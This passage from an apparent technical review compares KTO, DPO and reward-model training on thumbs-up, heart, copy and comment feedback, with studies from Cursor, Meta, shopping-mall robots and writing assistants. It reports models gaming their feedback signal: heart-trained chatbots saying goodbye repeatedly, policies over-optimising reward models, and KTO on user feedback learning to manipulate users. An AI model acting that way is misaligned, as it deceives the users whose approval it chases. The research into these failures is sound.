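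The experiments don't settle the matter. A judge preferred DRO's replies to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons when both methods trained a 770-million-parameter model, and in 57.5% when they trained a 3-billion-parameter one. But DRO learned from graded scores, while KTO learned only whether each score was above the batch average, so part of DRO's lead may come from that extra information. Results for BCO's curve, the $-\log\sigma$ loss, conflict. It did much worse than KTO's loss in Ethayarajh and colleagues' table, but Jung and colleagues matched or beat DPO with it after adding the shift.

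### Where KTO stands in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons found that KTO performs close to DPO, without the large lead reported in the first paper. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K problems, changing only the loss.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | KTO, GSM8K (%) | DPO, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
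| 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| 1.5 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 80.2 | 83.9 |

The low scores at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect answers in the wrong format. In a separate test at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs per method, no alternative, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about one percentage point and model size by about fifty. KTO may have been at a disadvantage because Li used the same learning rate throughout, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate.

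KTO did better than DPO in *Bathys* (2026), which trains agents to find answers by searching the web. On 200 questions from the BrowseComp test, KTO raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter agent from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. With a 27-billion-parameter agent, KTO raised accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%, while DPO lowered it to 63.5%. KTO's gain with the larger agent amounts to three questions, which could be luck.

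Labels can also apply to individual parts of an output. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits programs into functions, tests each one automatically, and applies a KTO loss to each function as well as to the whole program. A correct function can then get a positive label even when another function in the program is faulty. On the hardest benchmarks this beat ordinary KTO by roughly a tenth, though the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only about 5% of the tasks before this training. When the labels came from a language model instead of tests, they included too many failures and the training worked less well.

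Whether the replies are freshly generated may matter more than the choice of loss. Li found that online training beat DPO by about nine points at 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, agree that online training generally works better, but attribute this to the distorted way people perceive probabilities. They built that distortion into KTO and other losses, and report that the modified versions can match online training while using stored data and running up to six times faster. Fresh feedback from users is harder to obtain than fresh scores from a program, and repeated rounds of KTO on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate the users who provide it.

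### Learning online from accepted and rejected code

In 2025, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its Tab model on users' live reactions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that they wanted the model to show nothing when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome. They used a policy gradient to change the Tab model itself, rather than training a second model to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions.

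Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion is better than silence exactly when $p$, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. In general, a reward of $a$ for acceptance and $-b$ for rejection sets the threshold at $b/(a+b)$, just as the class weights do in KTO. Rewards of +1 and −1 would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

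Zero here is the reward for staying silent, an action against which the others are compared, whereas in COACH it means the trainer didn't respond. Raising the reward for every shown suggestion is therefore no longer harmless. If each were 0.1 higher, the threshold for showing a suggestion would fall to 15%, because the reward for staying silent would still be zero.

The policy gradient needs fresh data, so Jackson and colleagues release the new model to users after each update and collect their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and have fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

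Cursor's users give feedback without extra effort, but someone has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's system that also uses no reward model. The imitation's editor plugin records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who looks away from the screen for that long counts as disapproving.

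## When is a learned reward model worth having?

Cursor can do without a reward model because programmers accept or reject its suggestions within seconds. Most chatbots get far less feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can put a heart on a reply they like, do so for about 0.1% of messages. If the chatbot wrote five million new replies, users would give hearts to about 5,000. A reward model could score all five million, but its scores would be predictions of what users like, and some would be wrong.

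### From judgements to a new policy

Training with a reward model takes five steps:

1. People judge replies, either by comparing two replies to the same prompt or by approving or disapproving of single ones.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the judgements. They usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a whole reply.
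3. The current policy writes several new replies to each prompt.
4. The reward model scores them.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

Only step 2 depends on the kind of judgement. The logistic curve $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities in both cases:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad P(\text{thumbs-up})=\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

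Fitting adjusts the scores to make the judgements that people actually gave as probable as possible.

A common algorithm for step 5 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a reply's advantage is its score minus the average score of the replies to the same prompt. Suppose four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. If the policy later improves until its replies average 0.8, a reply that scores 0.6 has an advantage of −0.2. KTO would keep raising the probability of that reply if its stored label were a thumbs-up. The reward model stays fixed, but the advantages change with the policy's current behaviour, as COACH assumes a trainer's feedback does. Subtracting the average also cancels out any tendency of users to approve of everything after a pleasant chat.

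Binary labels work nearly as well as comparisons for training a reward model. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it was the preferred reply and 0 if it wasn't. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be harder to learn from, because the liked and disliked replies in this test answered the same mixture of prompts, which may not be true of real ratings.

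Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, found a small advantage for binary labels over comparisons. They fitted one reward model to yes-or-no labels for helpfulness and another to comparisons of the same replies. The yes-or-no model scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 71.4% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model picks the better reply. The comparison model scored 78.5% and 68.9%.

### What 100,000 thumbs can buy

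A direct method trained on 100,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can only reuse those 100,000 labelled replies, while a reward model fitted to the same ratings can score millions of new ones. Meta's experiment had about this ratio of labelled to new replies. Its reward model was trained on a million examples, of which 100,000 had heart reactions. Policy training then ran for roughly 10,000 steps, with batches of 128 prompts and four candidate replies per prompt, which comes to about five million replies. The heart model shared the scoring of these replies with separate models for helpfulness and safety.

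The extra scores extend the evidence from the thumbs to more replies without adding new evidence about people, and they are least reliable for the replies that differ most from the labelled ones. Training also pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model scores too highly. If the model wrongly gives its highest score to one reply in 1,000, a policy that picks the highest-scoring of four replies will pick one of these mistakes about 0.4% of the time, while a policy that picks from 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time.

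Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured this decline. They used a large model in place of human judges so that they could check a smaller reward model's accuracy on any reply. That accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the replies the smaller model had learned from. The policy's quality first rose and then fell because of over-optimisation, in which a policy gets better at scoring well on a measure but worse at what the measure stands for. Direct training on stored replies showed the same rise and fall, so avoiding a reward model does not avoid over-optimisation. Direct training also generally did worse than training with a reward model at the same distance from the starting model, and its best result was lower on all four datasets.

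A direct method avoids a good deal of computing. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, it requires neither fitting a reward model nor the reinforcement learning that follows. Each round of training for Meta's 70-billion-parameter policy occupied 256 high-end processors for one to two days. DPO is also more stable, because it resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of examples. However, training on newly generated replies removes one source of instability, the unlimited pressure to make stored bad replies less likely.

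Developers can also use a reward model for other purposes, and *DDO-RM* (2026) counts this reuse as its main conceptual advantage. Meta's researchers used theirs to test new versions of the chatbot before release. They scored replies from ten earlier versions, none of them trained to increase hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

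Developers can also examine a reward model before using it to train a policy. Han and colleagues looked at the replies that their reward model scored highest and found warm, emotional language and many farewells. They also found that the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it would probably improve only tone. A direct method learns no separate reward model. Developers can use the log-ratios of a DPO or KTO policy as scores, but they have to train the policy first.

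### Separating the reward model from fresh replies

Most comparisons of the two routes change two things at once, because the direct method learns from stored replies while the reward-model route uses both a reward model and fresh replies. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these factors by using one reward model throughout and varying only the age of the replies. The reward model ranked replies from Llama 3.1 8B, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst reply to each prompt.

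On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges replies to everyday requests, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. DPO raised this to 53.2% using replies written before training. It reached 81.6% when the policy wrote new replies after every ten updates, and 83.1% when it did so after every update. GRPO, which also used fresh replies at every update, reached 75.2%. Fresh replies therefore accounted for more than half of DPO's total gain, and its lower score without them was due to the old replies rather than to DPO itself.

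The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where an automatic checker replaced the reward model. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with stored replies, and to between 57% and 59% with newer ones. Generating new replies only once every 100 updates was enough to get the full benefit. With direct methods, people cannot judge replies after every update, but they could judge a new batch every so often. Cursor and the designers of the instruction-following game already work in rounds like this.

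Tang and colleagues found that a policy has to see fresh replies at the right time in training to benefit much from them. They saved all the replies and labels from a successful online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them. On three of the four datasets, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original stored replies. Light shuffling did no harm. A weaker policy also gained little from learning on excellent replies from a fully trained one. A label seems to be most useful when it concerns something the learner currently does, which is also what the policy gradient requires.

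Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why learning a reward model first should produce a better policy than learning directly from the same judgements. They proved that both routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same standards and training finds the exact optimum. They then compared the routes on summarising online posts, using the same data, starting model and DPO loss. In the reward-model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model chose the best and worst for training. This route scored about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the preference data.

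In one variation, they replaced the original comparisons with new ones between summaries from the starting model, judged by GPT-4o. Training directly on those labels worked about as well as training on the reward model's labels for the same model's summaries. The reward model began to help only in a second round, when it labeled new summaries from the improved policy. The benefit came from having labels for those new summaries, since the reward model's labels were no better for training than GPT-4o's.

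A newer paper, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), reports mixed results from comparing DPO with training on reward scores. It measures each trained model's win rate against its original version. For a Gemma model, reward training had a higher win rate than DPO from both starting points. For a Qwen model, reward training had a higher win rate from one starting point (72.4% to 46.9%), but DPO had a higher one when the model had first learned to imitate good replies (82.0% to 73.8%). These figures exclude ties, which were common, and the paper didn't test the two methods directly against each other.

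### Is it easier to recognise a good reply than to write one?

Swamy and colleagues think using a reward model works better because judging an output is often simpler than producing one. A reader can recognise a good summary without being able to write one. If the rule for recognising good replies is simple, a reward model can learn it from few judgements. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule, while a direct method must search among many more.

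They tested this on two tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. With two-word summaries, training with a reward model beat direct training by at most about one percentage point. It brought no improvement when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human's summary, which a judge cannot assess without knowing that summary. Both results fit the theory, but they have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave the policy little room to move away from the labelled data, so fresh samples add less. In the overlap task, a reward model that has not seen the human's summary of a new post can hardly predict the score, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

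In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They used the change in a policy's log-probabilities as a score and compared it with an ordinary reward model. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The policy's scores picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the reward model, yet the policy never produced a correct route.

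This is because a score depends on how much training has changed a route's probability, not on how large that probability is. If training makes every correct route ten times more probable, a route whose probability rises from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-19}$ gets a high score, although the policy will almost never write it. A policy can therefore learn to identify correct routes without becoming likely to write them.

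Razin and colleagues argue instead that a policy's scores depend more on exact wording than a reward model's do. An ordinary reward model scores a reply from the network's internal summary of it, which is similar for replies that mean similar things. A policy's score is a sum over the reply's particular tokens, so raising it for one reply may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In their experiments, ordinary reward models scored paraphrased and translated replies better, but the policy's scores were as good or better when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code.

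In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that learning a policy directly is difficult because the policy has to look ahead. A reward model scores a finished reply, but a policy has to choose the first token, so it must learn how well replies that begin with that token usually turn out, which depends on its own later choices. A simple scoring rule can therefore be complicated to express as a policy that chooses one token at a time.

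They make this precise for replies of two tokens. Suppose the reward could depend on any of $d$ features of the first token but depends on only $k$. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the first rate is about 14 times smaller than the second, ignoring constants. But the estimator that achieves the reward model's rate has to search for the right set of features, which quickly becomes impractical. For a practical estimator, the guarantee is proportional to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is worse than DPO's guarantee when $n$ is large enough for the theorem on DPO's minimum error to apply. The result proves that the comparisons contain enough information for a reward model to do better, but not that ordinary training will extract it.

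Their other results concern what each model can represent, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can express people's real standard but the policy cannot express the ideal behaviour, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it loses no information by going through a reward model. If both are too limited, either can do better. Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, matched these predictions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns DPO and comparisons. None of these experiments trained one policy with KTO and another with a reward model on the same real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

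### Learning from hearts, copies and comments

Meta's experiment comes closest to real use, though it did not include a direct method for comparison. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They gave the heart model a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. They then randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

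| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million messages on top of about 1,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though the same user can send several.

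The side effects came from the signal. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers had seen farewells among the replies the reward model scored highest, so inspecting a reward model can reveal a problem like this without fixing it.

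The heart model also treats silence as disapproval, so a user who liked a reply but didn't react gives it the same label as one who hated it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct this for signals such as copying a reply. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a reply only if the user both likes it and is inclined to act. It estimates both probabilities for each reply and uses them to interpret a missing copy.

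Suppose a user likes a reply with probability 0.6. In answers to factual questions, where users copy 90% of what they like, a missing copy lowers that probability to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.1}{1-0.6\times0.9}\approx0.13.$$

In casual conversation, where they copy only 2%, it stays at about 0.6, so silence is almost no evidence there, although it is strong evidence in the first case. SABL applied similar reasoning to a trainer who withholds praise, but it assumed one pattern of silence per trainer, whereas ImplicitRM lets the pattern vary from reply to reply.

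The researchers simulated missing copies in three datasets with known true labels. On one safety dataset, the corrected reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated all missing feedback as dislike. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.926 on HarmBench, a safety test, with the corrected reward model and 0.838 with the uncorrected one.

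Real logs would be a harder test of ImplicitRM. A log of copies shows only the probability that a user likes a reply multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it copies it. If 60% of users like a reply and half of them copy it, it gets as many copies as a reply that 30% like and all of those copy. The proof that the correction removes bias assumes that the method has already estimated both probabilities correctly. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as a sign of approval, though a user might copy a bad answer to complain about it.

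Some of this bias is harmless in policy training. If users' inclination to react depends only on the prompt, it lowers the expected number of hearts by the same factor for every reply to that prompt, so the best reply still ranks first. The bias becomes a problem when one reply draws more reactions than another that users like just as much, as a warm goodbye does. In that case, the log alone is also not enough to separate how much users like a reply from how inclined they are to react to it.

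A thumbs-up also leaves out the reason for it. *RLBFF* recovers reasons from written comments. Its data came from more than 7,000 people who had written paragraphs about pairs of replies. A language model turned each paragraph into yes-or-no judgements on particular qualities, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept only the qualities that a reply's reviewers agreed on, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, a majority accepted 88.9% of it.

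The reward model receives a prompt, a reply and a named quality, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Developers can read the named quality and change it without new labels. By using named qualities instead of plain helpfulness labels, Wang and colleagues raised the RM-Bench score from 79.9% to 83.6% and the JudgeBench score from 71.4% to 76.3%. They then trained Qwen3-32B against a version of the reward model that reasons before it answers. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% when it was trained against a reward model fitted to comparisons. The comparison model did not reason first, so the named qualities may explain only part of the difference.

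### Choosing a route

A direct method suits products whose users react to most outputs, because new judgements arrive as fast as the policy changes. It also suits robots with a live trainer, who can judge what the robot does now, whereas a reward model fitted to earlier feedback may mix judgements from different stages of training. A direct method makes sense, too, when the policy needs only a small adjustment and will stay close to the labelled replies, when computing power is limited, or when the available reward model is weak in the subject at hand and would pass its errors on to the policy.

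A reward model is worth training when judgements are scarce and the policy still has to change a lot. It helps most with long outputs that are easier for people to judge than to produce, and when developers have to balance approval against other goals or test a system before release. Developers who use one need to keep collecting judgements on the policy's newest replies, where the reward model is least reliable. The experiments with delayed updates suggest that they can do this in occasional batches. A team that can collect such batches could also use them to train the policy with a direct method, and with enough labels in each batch it might not need the reward model.

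## When do sincere approvals misreport quality?

Direct methods and reward models both go wrong if people approve of the wrong things. Trainers can mean every press and still be mistaken, and the harm depends on how their mistakes fall across the available actions. To see why, write the average feedback for action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$m(s,a)=k\,\big[A^\pi(s,a)+c(s)+e(s,a)\big].$$

Here $A^\pi$ is the true advantage. The factor $k$ shrinks when the trainer sometimes presses the wrong button at random, $c(s)$ is any leniency or harshness that applies to every action in the state, and $e(s,a)$ is error that varies between actions. If the learner uses fresh presses and no long trace, a smaller positive $k$ only slows learning and $c(s)$ only adds noise, but $e(s,a)$ can change the direction of learning. A worse action earns more approval than a better one whenever its $e$ is higher by more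 than the gap between their advantages, so actions close in quality are the easiest to rank wrongly.

Most kinds of mistake can have either effect:

| Error | Only slows learning if | Changes its direction if |
|---|---|---|
| A press reaches the wrong action | That action is unrelated to the one the trainer meant | One action regularly follows another |
| The trainer's standard shifts | The learner uses each press at once | The learner reuses old presses |
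| The trainer leans towards praise | All actions benefit equally | Some actions attract more undeserved praise |
| The trainer misjudges the learner's policy | The mistake is about how well it usually does | The mistake is about what it will do next |
| The trainer lacks expertise | The trainer sometimes guesses at random | The same features mislead the trainer every time |
| The trainer judges before the result | Forecasts are equally wrong for every action | Some actions look better than they turn out |

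### Timing, standards and expertise

Suppose a robot can speed or cruise along a corridor. Its trainer presses "bad" when it speeds and "good" when it brakes, which it always does after speeding, and stays silent when it cruises. Count "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1. If the software credits 60% of presses to the action before the one the trainer meant, speeding receives an average of −0.4 from its own presses and +0.6 from those meant for braking. The total of +0.2 is higher than cruising's 0, so the robot learns to speed. The remedy is for the software to assume a delay between action and press that fits the trainer and the task, which requires calibration.

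*FRESH* (2020), a method that learns from binary judgements of states and actions, allows for trainers whose expectations change over time. A learner that pools old and new judgements may rank actions by when people judged them. For example, if a trainer's early judgements average 0.5 too high and later ones are accurate, an action that deserves 0.2 but was judged early averages 0.7 and ranks above one that deserves 0.5 and was judged later. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) tries to keep trainers' standards steady by showing them their earlier scores, which they may revise. This takes up trainers' time, and a perfectly steady standard would also remove the policy-dependent feedback that helps a learner limited to yes-or-no signals.

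Generosity also makes differences in quality harder to detect when the trainer can only say yes or no. Suppose a strict trainer approves of one action 60% of the time and another 40%. A generous trainer who turns 90% of those disapprovals into approvals would approve of them 96% and 94% of the time. The better action still gets approved more often, but the gap is a tenth as large, and telling the two apart takes about 20 times as many judgments.

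A trainer who misjudges what the learner will do next might approve of taking the narrow bridge because a competent robot would cross it. It is unclear how common this error is. People in the garden experiments rated the dog's current ability accurately, but those ratings were not forecasts of its next moves.

A trainer's lack of expertise is hardest to correct for when it is uneven across actions. Suppose 90% of actions are easy to judge, and a trainer labels 95% of those correctly but only 30% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 88.5%. If a learner uses this overall figure in the Advise formula, three labels of "right" for a hard action give a 99.8% probability that the action is right. Using the trainer's 30% accuracy on hard actions would give only 7%. Estimating reliability separately for each kind of action would help, but it requires enough actions of each kind with known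 answers.

Another remedy is to ask several people. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) combines binary feedback from several trainers, using a model of how far to trust each one. Even a majority vote helps if people's errors are independent. Three trainers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. But if a deceptive action fools each trainer 60% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

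Collecting several labels for the same trial is also an inefficient way to reduce random error. On average, a press from a trainer who is right 70% of the time moves the policy 0.4 times as far as a press from a trainer who is never wrong. Three of these less accurate presses, each on a different trial, move it 1.2 times as far, while a majority verdict from three presses on one trial moves it 0.57 times as far. Extra presses are therefore more useful on new trials, unless trials are expensive or the aim is to find out which trainers to trust.

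*FRESH* also lets trainers answer "not sure". For a learner like COACH, however, abstaining can count against an action. An action's score rises on average only if its feedback is above the learner's average, so if a trainer approves of familiar actions and says nothing about an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar action becomes less likely. The learner can avoid this by subtracting the average feedback on judged actions from each new judgment, and making no update when the trainer gives none. It then has to keep a running average for each state.

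### Who presses the button?

Missing feedback is a bigger problem when users choose whether to respond. Users rarely heart Meta AI's messages, and Han and colleagues found that the hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users also tend not to reward refusals, even proper ones, so the heart model sometimes penalised them. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on a separate safety model.

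Reactions carry some information about satisfaction. New users whose rate of heart reactions on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the thumbs-down rate was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people may return to a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its answers.

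A small group can also outvote everyone else. Suppose 80% of users like one style of reply and dislike another, and the other 20% feel the opposite. If the minority is more than four times as likely to rate a reply, its preferred style gets the higher average rating, even though every rating is sincere. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would reduce statistical uncertainty without correcting the error.

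In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that people write in their messages, such as "Great job!" or a request for a correction. They used conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, which offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. In 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare.

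In both LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because users praised models for going along with inappropriate requests. These prompts had the lowest quality in LMSYS, where many were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, but the highest average quality in WildChat. The meaning of praise therefore depends on why people are using the system.

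Liu and colleagues then trained two models with KTO, treating praised replies as desirable and criticised ones as undesirable. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

| Model and test | Before training | KTO on LMSYS | KTO on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
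| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

The model that started out weaker mostly improved, while the stronger one gained almost nothing on the easier test and got worse on the harder one. Noisy feedback from users may not fully explain these results, because the experiment also relied on GPT-4o-mini to identify that feedback. When GPT-4o-mini had to sort every message in a conversation into praise, criticism or neither, it agreed with the human labels only 55% of the time.

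An automatic judge could avoid non-response by scoring every reply, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' feedback contains information that language models can't detect. The alternative is to correct for who responds, as Wang and colleagues did for simulated missing copies.

### One robot, three definitions of success

A press can be accurate about what it measures and still be a poor guide to quality. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It chose among six ways of speaking, which combined three speeds with concise or detailed answers. The researchers trained it separately on three yes-or-no signals:

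- The visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7.
- The conversation ended with thanks or a farewell.
- The conversation had at least two turns.

They counted only ratings of 6 or higher as successes, because ratings in their earlier field studies had tended to be high and counting a 5 would have made most conversations successes. Visitors gave ratings on a tablet straight after the conversation. Three of the authors watched by video and judged the other signals by majority vote. The robot used Thompson sampling, which keeps a count of successes and failures for each action, draws a plausible success rate for each from those counts, and takes the action with the highest draw, so it tries promising actions more often.

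The table gives the success rate for each way of speaking and the number of conversations in which the robot used it.

| Speech | High rating | Thanks or farewell | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% of 44 | 33% of 96 | 60% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 49% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63% of 98 | 39% of 148 | 56% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 61% of 240 | 36% of 105 | 50% of 18 |
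| Fast, concise | 38% of 16 | 39% of 114 | 44% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 56% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 60% of 117 |

The robot gave detailed answers at normal speed in half its conversations when it learned from ratings, but in only 4% when it learned from the number of turns. With turn counts, it mostly spoke either slowly and concisely or fast and in detail. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success shapes what the robot learns.

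The evidence for particular preferences is weaker. With thanks or a farewell as the signal, four of the six ways of speaking had success rates between 33% and 39%, too close to rank. The three versions also ran on different days and floors, so their visitors may have differed. In a further 450 conversations, the robot spoke in a randomly chosen way and the researchers recorded all three signals. Fast speech did best on every signal. Fast, detailed speech received farewells in 47% of 74 conversations, after receiving none in eight earlier attempts. Most of the 450 conversations took place on holidays and most of the earlier ones on weekdays, so the difference may come from the visitors.

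The robot's main job was to give directions, but none of the signals recorded whether visitors found their way. To fix that, the designers would have to collect a different judgement, such as whether the visitor reached the right shop, which is harder to observe. Asking more people to label the same conversations would not help.

### Help that does not feel helpful

Even asking people how helpful an assistant is may not measure how much it improves their work. In a Microsoft Research experiment, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half used an ordinary chatbot. The others used a version that asked them to specify their message, reader and purpose, then offered choices about how to structure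 the task. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

A language model scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities after the researchers removed the formatting. The questioning assistant raised the average score for the first brief by 0.089 points (95% interval 0.023 to 0.155), a modest gain of a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters, who saw the formatting, scored a sample of 107 briefs and found a larger gain of 0.44 points. But users rated the questioning assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale (interval 0.17 to 0.51).

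Kewenig and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but a learner that used them as its approval signal would, on average, stop asking the questions that had improved the briefs. The questioning assistant took people 28 minutes instead of 16 and felt more demanding, so users may have been right that its help was not worth the effort. Their ratings were still a poor guide to the quality of the briefs.

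Some of the benefits also appeared only after people had given their ratings. Those who had used the questioning assistant wrote slightly better second briefs without it. In a follow-up survey three days later, which only 159 people answered, 65% of those who had used the assistant could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others.

Other writing tools show a similar gap between approval and benefit. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), 110 people writing gratitude letters or reflections rated an AI's prompts and liked about 87% of them. Those who liked more prompts reported a better experience, but their life satisfaction and mood did not improve detectably more. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) covers 38 sessions with an AI reviewer of scientific papers. Users found the system less helpful the more critical it was. Their lower ratings may be justified, since they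 also rated its comments on weaknesses as the least accurate part.

A finer scale can convey the size of a difference, but it would not have corrected the writing assistant's helpfulness ratings, which already had five levels. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, collected yes-or-no feedback on a robot task from one group of online workers and numerical scores from another. People who gave scores were less consistent when they judged the same behaviour again, but the scores still improved learning when the researchers processed them properly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how much they preferred one robot movement to another. The robot learned significantly better from the slider than from plain choices, which people found only slightly easier to give.

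### Waiting for the result

If people judge too early, the obvious remedy is to ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Language models played the customers and supplied the judgements. One chatbot learned from judgements given as soon as the conversation ended, and the other from judgements given after a simulation had shown the customer how the purchase turned out.

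The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features were hidden. People rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

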